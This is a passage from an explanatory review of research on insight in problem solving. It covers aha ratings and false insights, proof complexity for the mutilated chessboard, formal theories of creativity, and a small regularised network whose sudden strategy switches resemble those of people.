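These findings are the most direct signs of representational change in this literature, but they are weaker evidence for a separate process. Every region involved also has ordinary functions. The two visual regions help people recognise objects whether or not they feel an aha, and the pattern change grew with the strength of that feeling instead of dividing solutions into two kinds. When Becker and colleagues separated the three ratings, activity in the hippocampus tracked certainty, not suddenness. Most correct identifications also took only a few seconds, so participants had hardly reached an impasse.

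Other imaging studies have the same limitation. In *Cognitive conflict and restructuring*, people watched magic tricks in a scanner and received cues that either fitted or contradicted their first belief about how the trick was done. The contradicting cues led to more solutions and were accompanied by more activity in a mainly visual network. Sandkühler and Bhattacharya (2008), in *Deconstructing Insight*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp and linked strong restructuring to greater excitation at the right front of the brain. Different brain activity in two conditions can reflect different mechanisms, or the same mechanism working on different material or working harder.

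### Solving with a busy mind

A factor that affects ordinary search but not insight would be better evidence that insight is a separate process. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is the obvious candidate because step-by-step solving needs it to keep track of moves and partial results. *Working Memory Facilitates Insight Instead of Hindering It* (Chuderski and Jastrzębski, 2017) describes the competing predictions. People with better working memory should also do better on insight problems if insight is not a special process, but should have no advantage, or even do worse, if it is.

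Some experiments support the idea that insight is a separate process. When a second task took up more of people's attention, they found fewer solutions without an aha and took longer over them, while solutions with an aha hardly suffered. By contrast, *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (2026) cites evidence that thinking aloud disrupts insight more than analysis. In *Working Memory Capacity, Attentional Focus, and Problem Solving*, Wiley and Jarosz (2012) suggested why a good working memory might sometimes be a handicap. It helps people ignore distractions and narrow their search, which is useful when they are searching in the right place, but too much focus can hurt performance on creative problems.

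In *Much Ado About Aha!* (2018), Chuderski and Jastrzębski tested the prediction on a much larger scale, giving 318 adults insight problems, four reasoning tests and 13 working-memory tasks. People who did well on the reasoning and memory tests also strongly tended to do well on the insight problems. In *The role of working memory capacity* (2020), Ellis and colleagues likewise concluded that working memory matters both for analytic problems and for problems, such as remote associates, whose answers must satisfy several conditions at once.

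These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers sorted their material differently. Chuderski and Jastrzębski counted success on problems classed as insight problems, however people solved them. The researchers who used the second task sorted solutions by whether people reported an aha. Someone may use working memory to understand a puzzle, try the obvious moves and remember which ones failed, and then have the decisive idea with little effort. Working memory would then predict success even if the last step hardly used it. In *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators*, DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) made a similar argument in reply to Chuderski and Jastrzębski, that insight draws on both demanding processes and looser associations that need less control.

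Sorting solutions by feeling can also sort them by speed. In the Mooney experiment, people took about 2.7 seconds over solutions with a strong insight and 5.1 seconds over the others. If aha solutions are usually quick, a second task has less time to interfere with them. Their resistance to mental load may therefore show only that they are easy to reach, not that they come from a different system.

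Robert Weisberg's integrated theory of 2015 accommodates both sides. In it, a solver first looks for a method that worked on a similar problem, then turns to general strategies if none fits. Failure often yields new information, which the solver may use to see the problem differently through ordinary reasoning. The solver reaches a true impasse only when failure yields nothing new, and Ohlsson's less deliberate kind of restructuring may then take over. Insight in the full Gestalt sense is then one of several routes to the same answer, and probably not the most common. The theory is hard to refute because it allows so many routes, but it predicts that people will often solve "insight problems" without getting stuck.

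In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) asked 377 students to report the first move they thought of on four puzzles that usually mislead people. Of the 382 correct solutions, 218 came from students whose first move was right.

### Aha feelings and wrong answers

Wiley and Miller also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each solution felt like an aha moment. The feeling was strongest in students who had been right from the start. If it marked restructuring, it should have been strongest in those who began with the wrong idea and then found the right one. On the two matchstick puzzles, people who recovered from a wrong start reported no more of an aha than people whose final answer was wrong. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have restructured the problem before they wrote down a first move, but that would have to be very common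 to reverse the result.

The feeling carries some information about whether an answer is right. On all four puzzles, correct answers received higher average ratings than wrong ones. On the triangle of circles, for example, the averages were 3.60 and 2.25. But the ratings for wrong answers were well above the minimum. Wrong answers to one matchstick puzzle averaged 2.76, higher than the 2.52 average for correct answers to the other.

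Psychologists call an aha moment that comes with a wrong answer a false insight. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, 65.3% of correct identifications came with a strong feeling of insight, but so did 40.5% of wrong ones. "Strong" here means the upper half of the ratings, so these are not rates of full-blown aha moments. The feeling's reliability also depends on how often people are right overall. If half of all answers were correct, about 38% of those with a strong feeling would still be wrong. On harder problems, that share would be higher.

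False insights can also last. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe found that people were more likely to repeat a wrong explanation of a magic trick on a later test if it had first come to them as an insight. Becker and colleagues left wrong answers out of their imaging analysis, so their results can't show whether a false insight involves the same change in the brain as a true one.

Wiley and Miller explain an aha rating as a judgement people make from several cues, including how easily the answer came and how pleased they are to have it. This fits studies they review in which people reported an aha after merely being shown the answer, or after an irrelevant change made the material easier to process. It also explains why ordinary logic problems produce the feeling.

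### What a sudden feeling can show

The feeling of insight does carry some information about how a problem was solved. In the matchstick experiment, people who turned to the plus sign late found their solution more sudden and surprising than those who turned to it early. Their pleasure and certainty did not follow the same pattern. Suddenness therefore seems to be the part of an aha experience that is most informative about the course of the solution, and a single overall rating may hide it. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that people sense the distance between the new encoding and the answer, so the solution feels sudden when one step remains, but the feeling fades if they still have to search. This would also explain why the nine-dot problem, with its several obstacles, produces few aha moments.

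But a solution can feel sudden without being produced suddenly. Kizilirmak and colleagues discuss a theory that a sense of closeness to the solution builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold. Suppose evidence for the right answer grows by one unit every ten seconds, and the solver becomes aware of it at ten units. The solver would report nothing for 100 seconds and then a sudden insight, although the process never changed speed. Experiments on anagrams fit this theory. Bilalić and colleagues describe work by Ellis, Glaholt and Reingold in which people began to ignore a letter that didn't belong several seconds before they found the word. Their gaze shifted away from the letter gradually, even when the answer seemed to come suddenly.

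The feeling is no better as a guide to what caused the new idea, which can seem to come from nowhere even when a hint prompted it. In a classic experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution is to set one swinging like a pendulum. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) note that people often solved it soon after a hint that they said they hadn't noticed. In later experiments, hints shown too briefly for people to see them improved performance as much as fivefold.

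The feeling that an answer came suddenly is fair evidence that the solver had little awareness of the steps leading to it, and weaker evidence that the answer is right, but it isn't evidence that there were no steps. The best evidence for a separate process comes from experiments under mental load, which suggest that the decisive idea sometimes takes little deliberate effort. That doesn't prove there is a special faculty for solving problems, since recognising a face takes little effort too. Restructuring is better supported, by eye movements and brain activity as well as by solvers' reports, but none of these results rules out a search that runs mostly outside awareness and can change how it encodes the problem.

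## The mutilated chessboard: when a new representation replaces a long search

If each domino covers two neighbouring squares, 32 dominoes can cover the 64 squares of a chessboard. Removing two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares, the right number for 31 dominoes. Can 31 dominoes cover them? The philosopher Max Black published this puzzle, the mutilated chessboard, in 1946. In 1964 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed it as a test for programs that prove theorems. The puzzle is a good example of how much a change of representation helps, because logicians have worked out how much work the puzzle takes without one.

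People usually begin by laying dominoes. They place 30, find that the last two squares don't touch, move a few dominoes and end up with two other squares that don't touch. This can go on for a very long time. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover a whole chessboard, and the number of ways to nearly cover the mutilated one is also enormous. The solver can't infer from one failure whether the next attempt will work.

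The short solution uses the colours. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour. Suppose both missing corners are white, so that 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one black and one white square. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, but the board has 32 and 30, so no covering exists. The argument also explains the failed attempts, since 30 dominoes use up all the white squares and leave two black ones, which cannot be neighbours.

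A solver who thinks of this counts colours instead of working out where each domino goes. The same short argument works for a board with a thousand squares on each side.

### Making the colours easier to notice

In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people find the colour argument. Many people don't find it, and one graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Kaplan and Simon gave each person one of four boards: a blank one, one with ordinary alternating colours, one with squares labelled alternately "black" and "pink", and one with squares labelled alternately "bread" and "butter".

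People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and needed fewer hints. People with the other two boards fell in between. This is probably because everyone knows chessboards have colours and so ignores them, while the word "butter" on a square seems to need an explanation. One person with the bread-and-butter board could fit only 30 dominoes and began to wonder whether the words mattered. This person then saw that every domino had to cover a bread and a butter. Both missing squares were breads, so two butters would always remain.

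Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search twice. They first search for a covering, and when that fails they search for another way to describe the problem. Kaplan and Simon tested four things that could narrow this second search: features that stand out, earlier knowledge, hints, and general rules of thumb. The most widely useful rule, they argued, is to notice what stays the same. On the chessboard, the positions of the two leftover squares change from one attempt to the next, but their colours never do. (In the tennis puzzle, the total that keeps coming out at 108 is a clue of the same kind.)

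*What makes an insight problem?* describes Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception to the general failure of search theories to explain insight. The solving times support their account less strongly than that suggests, because a more noticeable clue should help on almost any theory, including Ohlsson's, in which failure loosens the old encoding without deliberate search. The times do show that noticing the two kinds of square is the hard part for people. Kaplan and Simon's account is distinctive for its rule about what stays the same, which specifies where a stuck solver should look.

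### How long a proof has to be

For programs that prove theorems, the difference between laying dominoes and counting colours can be measured exactly. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) describes the usual way to give such a program the puzzle. Each place where a domino could go gets a variable, which is true only if a domino lies there. The ordinary cut board has 108 such places. A square in the middle of the board has four neighbours, so four dominoes could cover it. One condition requires at least one of the four, and six more each prevent two of them from both being placed. The program has to find values that meet the conditions for every square, or prove that there are none, and the conditions contain no information about colour.

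Most programs of this kind, called SAT solvers, rely on resolution, a proof system with one rule. The rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". This is valid because if A is true, C must be true, and if A is false, B must be true.

Two corners remain on the board. Either a horizontal domino H or a vertical domino V must cover the first, so "H or V" holds. Another domino, W, would overlap H on the square next to that corner, so "not H or not W" holds too. Resolution combines these into "V or not W", which means that if W is on the board, V must be too. To prove that no covering exists, a solver keeps deriving statements until it reaches a contradiction, such as A together with not A.

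In 2001 Dantchev and Riis proved that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the size of the board. Alekhnovich also proved an exponential bound in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004). A solver that uses only resolution on these conditions would therefore take exponentially long just to write the proof down, even if its search made the right choice at every step.

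A programmer can treat the puzzle as pairing each black square with a neighbouring white one, and standard matching algorithms quickly determine whether such a pairing exists, even on large boards. The exponential growth therefore comes from combining this encoding with this rule, not from the puzzle itself.

Pointing out the colours to the solvers isn't enough. Heule and colleagues note that keeping only half of the conditions builds the colours into the problem. Each square of the more common colour must then have at least one domino, and each square of the other colour at most one. Resolution proofs remain just as long, because the solver has fewer conditions and no new rule. Cutting planes, a proof system that can add inequalities, finishes almost at once. Adding the conditions for the 32 black squares shows that there are at least 32 dominoes, and adding those for the 30 white squares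 shows that there are at most 30.

Noticing the colours was enough for Kaplan and Simon's volunteers because they could already count, but a resolution solver also needs a new kind of inference step.

### A program that finds another short argument

One way to supply new moves is to let a proof define new variables. For example, a single variable could stand for "at least three dominoes cross from the second row to the third" in all later steps. Logicians call this extended resolution, and it allows short proofs of the chessboard result. But the possible definitions are unlimited, and extended resolution includes no method for choosing useful ones.

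Heule, Kiesl and Biere used a different proof system, PR, which needs no new variables. A PR proof can add a condition that doesn't follow from the others, as long as the addition can't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, fill a two-by-two block that two vertical dominoes could also fill. Any covering that contains the horizontal pair can therefore be changed into another covering by swapping in the vertical pair. A proof can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere, even though the puzzle allows it, because if any covering existed, one without such pairs would exist too.

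A second ban covers a horizontal domino directly above two upright ones. Sliding the upright pair up one square and moving the horizontal domino to the bottom fills the same six squares. Each swap either removes two horizontal dominoes or moves one further down, so the swaps must eventually end. The two bans leave so few arrangements that an ordinary solver can finish the proof in time that grows only as about the cube of the board's width.

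Heule and colleagues found this argument, which doesn't use colour, by studying proofs from a modified solver that wasn't especially good at chessboards. Some of the conditions the solver had added stood out because they mentioned only two dominoes. The researchers worked out why these were valid and wrote a tool to list all of them. Producing a proof for a 50-by-50 board then took about a second, while no entrant in a 2018 solver competition had managed even 19 by 19 within 5,000 seconds. The 50-by-50 proof has fewer than 92,000 PR steps, but translating it for a formally verified checker expanded it to nearly 19 million steps.

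*Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019), a companion paper, describes SaDiCaL, a solver that carries out this process without a human reader. Like other solvers, it makes provisional choices and works out their consequences. Before each new choice, it also solves a small side problem, which is to find a replacement for its current choices that leaves the rest of the problem at least as easy. If a replacement exists, it bans the current choices and moves on. An improved side problem leaves out conditions that the solver can already derive from the rest of the problem. The times below, in seconds, compare SaDiCaL with the winner of the 2018 competition.

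| Board | Competition winner | SaDiCaL, original side problem | SaDiCaL, improved side problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 52 | over 3,600 | 13 |
| 16 × 16 | 380 | over 3,600 | 16 |
| 17 × 17 | 2,418 | over 3,600 | 26 |
| 18 × 18 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 44 |

The winner took roughly seven times as long with each extra row and column, as one would expect from the theorems. SaDiCaL's time rose much more slowly, but only with the improved side problem. The stronger moves didn't help until the program also had a good test for when to apply them. They also have a drawback, since ordinary solvers still beat SaDiCaL on many simpler problems.

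The length of resolution proofs was SaDiCaL's obstacle, and Heule and colleagues removed it by enlarging the set of allowed moves. The program then searched among the new moves and found patterns that nobody had pointed out to it. The researchers think computers should solve such problems by finding their own short arguments rather than by imitating human thinking. The result supports their view about finding arguments, but it does not show whether a program could have found the larger set of moves.

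### Exploring a space or transforming it

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, held in *Precis of The creative mind* (1994) that computational ideas can explain, at least in outline, how creativity is possible. She distinguished between exploring a conceptual space, which is the range of ideas that a style or a set of rules allows, and transforming it by changing the rules. Her favourite example is the structure of benzene. Chemists had pictured carbon atoms joined in chains until August Kekulé proposed that they could form a ring. Boden thought that the most radical ideas come from transformation. But in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), she denied that creativity is a special "faculty" and counted searching a problem space among the everyday abilities that support it.

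Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, expresses the distinction mathematically. He begins with a universe of all possible concepts, finished or unfinished. A set of rules R defines which concepts belong to the current space, a second set T describes the creator's technique for getting from one concept to the next, and a third set E determines how valuable a concept is. Exploring means starting from an empty concept, applying T repeatedly, and keeping the results that are valuable according to E. An expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach use the same R but different T.

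R and T have to be written in some language, so the possible rule sets are strings in that language and form a universe of their own. That universe can have its own rules for which strings count as proper rule sets, its own technique for getting from one to another, and its own standard of value. A new rule set is valuable if it leads to new concepts that are valuable according to E. Wiggins concludes that transformation is exploration one level up, carried out on rule sets instead of concepts.

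The argument is sound as a formal description. It also implies that transformation is not always a greater achievement than search, since a new rule might admit only one extra concept, while a hard search under the old rules might find something remarkable.

In Wiggins's terms for the person laying dominoes, R admits arrangements of dominoes, T adds or moves one, and E accepts a complete covering. No arrangement covers the board, so the space contains nothing of value, which Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. More effort can't help, and the solver has to change R or E.

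The framework has a gap when applied to the resolution solver. A proof counts as reachable if T arrives at it after any finite number of steps, and every cut board has a resolution proof of finite length. By this definition the solver is not stuck, even if the proof would take longer than the age of the universe. Resolution differs from the stronger systems in how many steps the proof takes. Because the framework treats all reachable ideas as equally reachable, it leaves out the main benefit of a better representation, which is reaching the proof in far fewer steps.

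Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), come closer to expressing it. They drop the rules about what belongs to a space and describe a representation by how likely it makes each new idea, given the ideas the solver has already had. In their account, Kekulé was unlikely to think of a benzene ring because it was too unusual, not because it was invalid. When a solver gets stuck, it looks for a different way to organise the space, which changes how likely each idea is.

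Luke and Cronin also doubt that the upper level, the search among representations, works like the search within one. They expect it to be much slower and to need a different measure of success. One candidate is the best or average result that a representation has produced so far. This could work for a composer who writes many tunes in each style, but it is little use for the chessboard, where every encoding scores zero until one of them solves the puzzle.

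### What calling it search explains

Johnson, in *Search and notions of creativity* (2005), pointed out how easily the word "search" can be applied too broadly. Everything a person does lies within the space of physically possible actions, so every creative act explores that space. But nobody can imagine actually searching it, so the comparison with search is no longer useful. The same is true of Wiggins's universe of rule sets. If it contains every possible encoding, it contains the right one, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find it.

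Wiggins partly admits the problem. He proposes using a valuable but undiscovered concept to guide the change when a creator's technique fails. But he sees no clear way to pick this concept except at random or with an "oracle" (an outside source of right answers), though a systematic search might work where feasible.

Gentili gives a more detailed version of the difficulty in *Computational-level analysis of insight problem solving*. He examined a formal model of the theory that people alternate between search, impasse and representational change, and applied it to an old puzzle attributed to Alcuin, a scholar at Charlemagne's court. A staircase has 100 steps, with one pigeon on the first, two on the second, up to 100 on the last, and the task is to find the total number of pigeons. Adding them step by step takes 99 additions. Alcuin paired the first step with the 99th, the second with the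 98th and so on, which gives 49 pairs, each with 100 pigeons. The steps with 50 and 100 pigeons are left over, so the total is 4,900 + 150 = 5,050.

Gentili had to write a move called "Alcuinus Insight" into the model's input to get this solution, together with a constraint that blocked the move at first. When plain addition proves too long, the model lifts the constraint and rearranges the steps. This restructures the problem in the technical sense, but the model hasn't discovered anything. An earlier search could explain where the move came from, but that search would need its own moves, which would also need explaining, and so on without end.

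Gentili stops the regress by supposing that people start with a few basic operations that can be combined to produce every possible computation, so no new insight needs an ingredient from outside. But this guarantees only that the right encoding exists among the combinations. Gentili also proved that the model is uncomputable without a limit on the number of steps, meaning that no procedure could always determine whether a solution exists. A workable theory of insight therefore has to include a rule for when to give up on an encoding.

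Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, had earlier built a program that does switch encodings without any special mechanism for insight. It models Duncker's candle problem with a small network of units that excite or suppress one another. One unit stands for the box and tacks together, and others stand for the box and the tacks separately. The network reached a solution with its fourth idea when Kaplan gave the separate units more input, as labels on a picture might do for a person, and with its tenth when he favoured the combined unit. Similarly, 95% of people used the box in their first solution when a picture had labels for everything, compared with 65% when it had none. But Kaplan had put both encodings into the network, and he judged each of its ideas and told it which were wrong. The model shows that switching between available encodings needs no special mechanism, but it doesn't show how a new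 encoding becomes available.

Guidance can greatly shorten the search for a new representation. Suppose a solver already has the idea of sorting the 62 squares into two groups so that every domino, wherever it lies, covers one square from each. Exactly one of the 2^61 ways to split the squares has this property, and 2^61 is about 2.3 billion billion, far too many to find it by guessing. But a solver who puts one square in the first group must put its neighbours in the second, their other neighbours in the first, and so on. After 61 forced steps, the chessboard colouring is complete. The solver can also check that the colouring has the property before knowing whether it will settle the puzzle.

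Calling representational change a search explains something here because it specifies the candidates, the test and the effort required. The test comes from Kaplan and Simon's rule about what stays the same. It also helps that more than one encoding works. Shmuel Winograd found a proof that ignores colour and counts the vertical dominoes that cross from each row to the next. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes fill an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must cross into the second row. The same reasoning, applied row by row, shows that an odd number cross each of the seven boundaries, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. By symmetry, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but a covering needs 31.

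The calculation depends on the idea of sorting squares into groups, which the student with 61 pages of notes never reached. That idea can come from other problems. Someone who has used odd and even numbers to rule things out before has a good reason to try them here, and doesn't need an oracle to suggest them. So the chessboard gives no reason to think that insight requires more than search, provided that the search includes encodings and uses experience to rank them. This view is harder to defend for problems where experience doesn't help and a good encoding shows no sign of being useful until it is complete. The same difficulty limits what gradient descent can find.

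## A hidden colour rule learned by people and by a tiny network

Gradient descent makes only small corrections, yet a network with only two inputs can go well over a hundred trials without using a helpful clue and then abruptly start using it. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared such networks with people who had the same clue available, and found similar behaviour in both.

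### Moving dots and an unannounced clue

In each trial, people saw a cloud of 200 dots, all orange or all purple, for up to two seconds and pressed one of two keys. Some of the dots drifted together along a diagonal while the others moved in random directions. One key was correct for drift towards the upper left or lower right, and the other for drift towards the upper right or lower left. Nobody told people to watch the motion, so they had to work out the rule from a happy or sad face that appeared after each answer. In the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people answered correctly about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

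For the first 400 trials, the colour of the dots was random. Then, without announcement, orange always went with one key and purple with the other. Anyone who noticed could ignore the motion and get nearly every answer right. After 400 more trials, the researchers asked people what they had noticed, then told them the rule before a final block.

The results come from 99 people aged 18 to 30. Another 96 did not learn the motion rule well enough to continue to the second part, and 34 dropped out or had technical problems. The sample therefore includes only people who were already good at using the motion rule, though earlier studies without this filter found similar switches.

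Löwe and colleagues looked for three features of insight. To measure suddenness, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials and took its steepest slope. Twenty other people did a version in which colour never became useful, so any steep rise among them was due to chance. A switch counted as sudden if it was steeper than every rise in this control group. Of the 99 people, 49 switched suddenly, and their accuracy rose from 62% in the 50 trials before the switch to 83% in the 50 after. Fitting each person separately avoids the problem with averages that makes the eye-movement studies of matchstick sums hard to interpret.

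The switches were selective, meaning that only some people made them. Those who switched did so an average of 130 trials after colour had become useful, but some switched almost at once and others after about 300 trials.

In the questionnaire, 57 people said they had used colour, and 39 of them were among the 49 sudden switchers. The other 18 did not show a jump steep enough to count as a sudden switch, so some of them may have learned the rule gradually.

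### A network with two gates

The matching network receives two numbers in each trial, one for motion and one for colour. It multiplies each number by a weight and then by a second adjustable number, called a gate. It adds the two results and a little noise, and the sign of the total determines which key it chooses. A gate at zero blocks its input, however large the weight.

After each trial, gradient descent adjusts both weights and both gates to reduce this quantity:

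½ (total − correct answer)² + λ (size of motion gate + size of colour gate)

The correct answer is 1 or −1. The second part is a penalty on open gates, and its strength, λ (lambda), was 0.07. Such penalties, known as regularisation, reduce a network's reliance on inputs that contribute little. Löwe and colleagues also added a small random number to every adjustment.

They trained 99 networks and tuned the motion signal in each so that the network's accuracy matched one person's. Colour was random for the first 800 trials, and the penalty kept the colour gate closed. After colour became useful, 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly, compared with 49 of the 99 people. The networks' delays averaged 175 trials, somewhat longer than the people's, and varied about as widely.

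The closeness of 46 and 49 is not very impressive in itself. Löwe and colleagues chose the value of λ arbitrarily, and a different value would have produced a different number. They also judged the networks against 99 control networks but the people against only 20 control participants, and the steepest rise among 99 will tend to be steeper than the steepest among 20. The model also doesn't explain who switches, because networks that switched were matched to people who switched no more often than chance. It is harder to dismiss the finding that one simple, unchanging procedure can produce a long delay, a sudden jump and a split between learners.

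### A plateau without a trap

Two simplified examples help explain how gradual training can do this. The first leaves out the motion input, the noise and the penalty. The network only has to make the product of two numbers, a and b, equal to 1, and its error is ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent raises a at the rate b(1 − ab), and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If both numbers start tiny, neither grows quickly at first, because the growth of each depends on the size of the other.

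Suppose a and b start out equal, and write u for their product. With very small steps, the product changes at this rate:

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

Starting from u = 0.001, the product reaches 1% of its target at about t = 1.2, 10% at about t = 2.4 and 90% at about t = 4.6, so most of the progress comes in the second half of this period. If the product starts a thousand times smaller, it doesn't reach 10% until about t = 5.8, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units of time. With a single weight in place of the product, learning would be fastest at the start and then slow down.

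The flat stretch is a plateau near a saddle point. When a and b are both zero, the slope is zero, but raising them together reduces the error, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. A network that starts close to this point keeps improving during the plateau, but too slowly to notice. Löwe and colleagues credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli with showing in 2014 that such stages can occur even in linear networks, which only multiply and add.

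A weaker pattern in the data produces a smaller slope and therefore a longer plateau. This may help explain a result in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), in which networks learned a rule with some exceptions. The networks took a median of 48 trials to pass 60% accuracy on the stimuli that followed the rule, but 144 trials to do so on the exceptions. People also learned the rule first.

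### A trap that only noise can open

The second example puts the penalty back. A network has one input, with a gate g and a weight w. It is trained to minimise ½(1 − gw)² + λ|g|. Suppose the gate is closed, the weight is 0.04 and λ is 0.07, so the total error is 0.5. Opening the gate to 0.01 improves the fit by 0.0004 but adds a penalty of 0.0007, so the total error goes up. Changing the weight makes no difference, because the closed gate multiplies it by zero.

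No small step reduces the loss, so this is a local minimum. A much better setting is some distance away, with the gate at 0.5 and the weight at 2. There the fit is perfect and only a penalty of 0.035 remains.

The trap lasts as long as the weight is smaller than λ. With a weight of 0.5, opening the gate to 0.01 would improve the fit by about 0.005, several times the penalty. Gradient descent alone never moves the weight while the gate is closed, because every value of the weight gives the same error. Random nudges can move it, and for the same reason nothing pushes it back. Once the weight has drifted past λ, the gate can start to open. The gate and weight then increase each other's growth, as a and b did. A drift in the negative direction works equally well, because the gate can become negative too.

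The full network needs a larger weight than this, because its colour signal has an average size of only 0.22 and the motion input already accounts for part of the answer. The colour gate opens roughly when 0.22 times the weight times the remaining error exceeds 0.07. With a weight of 0.4, the remaining error has to be about 0.8, close to its value with no motion signal. With a weight of 1.2, an error of 0.27 is enough.

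### Lucky weights and different penalties

Those two weights are the averages that Löwe and colleagues measured on the first trial in which colour was useful. Colour weights averaged 1.2 in size in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others, although the colour gates were almost closed in both groups. The researchers call this difference "silent knowledge".

The name is misleading because colour had been random up to that point, so the weights could not contain any information about what it would later mean. Luck is a better explanation. Over 800 trials, random nudges of the size that Löwe and colleagues used would move a weight an average of about 1.1 from its starting point. The actual colour weights averaged about 0.8, which is fairly close.

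Löwe and colleagues agree that the weights came from noise, but they conclude that momentary noise matters more than accumulated noise, because the accumulated noise had a similar average in both groups. The averages can't settle this, because positive and negative drifts cancel out even though both help to open the gate. In Löwe's doctoral thesis, *Insight under the learning lens* (2024), accumulated noise in the colour weights averaged about zero in both groups but varied more among the networks that switched, with a standard deviation of 0.8 compared with 0.5. This points against their conclusion, since a wider spread would be expected if a large drift in either direction helps.

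Several experiments on the networks support this account. Giving 99 new networks the average weights of the successful ones raised the share that switched suddenly from 46.5% to 70.7%, so a large weight helped but did not guarantee a switch. No network switched suddenly when trained without noise, and all of them did with enough noise. Noise in the motion weight and gate made hardly any difference, but a little noise in the colour weight and gate was enough to produce sudden switches. Noise in the weights was more effective than noise in the gates, presumably because the penalty keeps pulling a gate back towards zero. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later.

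The type of penalty matters as much as its strength. Löwe's thesis compares the original penalty, which is proportional to the size of the gate, with a squared penalty and with no penalty. The squared penalty almost disappears when the gate is near zero. In the second example, opening the gate to 0.01 adds a penalty of about 0.0000035, so opening it would be worthwhile even with a weight of 0.04. This removes the trap and leaves only the plateau. Löwe also repeated the comparison with larger networks that had a hidden layer of 48 units.

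| Penalty on the gates | Small networks that switched | Average delay, small networks | Networks with a hidden layer that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 46% | 175 trials | 18% |
| Proportional to the square | 96% | 100 trials | 52% |
| None | 99% | 70 trials | 79% |

Only the first penalty made the small networks behave like people, and it also made them worse at the task. By the last block before people learned the rule, accuracy on the hardest trials was 97% with the squared penalty and 100% with no penalty, compared with 82% for people. A network without a penalty found the colour rule quickly and more gradually, without anything like an insight. Löwe and colleagues suggest that the first penalty might be useful in more complex tasks, where a learner has to ignore many things, but they did not test this.

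It is also uncertain whether anything similar happens in the brain. Löwe recorded people's brain activity during a nap between two sessions of the dot task. People were more likely to discover the rule afterwards if they had reached N2 sleep, which is deeper than dozing. The balance between slow and fast brain activity during the nap predicted discovery better than the sleep stage alone, and other researchers have linked that balance to regularisation. But that link is indirect, and a nap could help in many other ways.

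### Does opening a gate count as restructuring?

An obvious objection is that the network only changed how much it relied on an input it already had. Its designers gave it colour as a separate number from the start, and it could only weigh that number against one other. The network did nothing comparable to solving the mutilated chessboard, where a person has to switch from placing dominoes to counting colours, a different kind of activity with different objects.

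The people in the experiment were not at an impasse either. Like Luchins's pupils with their water jars, they had a method that more or less worked and no reason to look for another. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, which reports the nap study, also describes the colour rule as much simpler than the hidden rule in the number task used in earlier sleep research.

Löwe and colleagues accept part of this objection. They limit their claim to behaviour and say that current machines do not have aha moments, because the machines lack awareness of their own thinking. They also acknowledge that people in classic insight experiments actively look for a solution, whereas their own participants did not. But they regard the delay as similar to an impasse, since people do not notice the better method during it, and conclude that the task captures "a special case of the general insight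 phenomenon".

They are less consistent about restructuring. They describe the model as free of complex mechanisms such as restructuring, but also say they want to show how "fast representational restructuring" can occur in simple networks. An earlier conference summary by Löwe, Saxe and colleagues (2022), *Insight moments in neural networks and humans*, describes insight moments as the sudden discovery of useful task representations. These statements are compatible if restructuring means that the network comes to rely on a different feature, without a dedicated mechanism for making that change.

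If a representation includes which features a solver uses, then the network's representation did change, though only slightly. The change resembles relaxing a constraint, as when people solve the double-equals matchstick problem by beginning to use the plus sign, which they could see from the start. It is much less like splitting an X into two sticks or sorting squares into two groups, which require a feature the solver does not yet have. Chance moved the colour weight and the error signal then built on that change, much as idle play lined up Sultan's two rods before he used them.

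The experiment shows that a switch can be sudden, delayed and limited to some learners even if all of them learn by the same gradual procedure. This is good evidence against one argument for a special process, but it is not evidence that gradual learning can build a new feature.

Another possible objection is that Löwe and colleagues designed the gates by hand, but gates can also emerge through training. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), gates emerged in the second layer of an ordinary two-layer network when the researchers made that layer learn faster and regularised it. Without regularisation, the same network did not develop gates. The researchers still had to design the conditions that produced them.

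The network's dependence on feedback is a more serious problem for it as a model of people. In one version of the experiment, people received no feedback on individual trials after initial practice. According to Löwe's thesis, about a fifth of them still switched suddenly. The network could not have done so, because it needs the correct answer to calculate every adjustment. Perhaps people supplied the answers themselves by noticing which colour appeared when the motion was clear, but the model cannot do that.

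### Saddle points and bad minima in large networks

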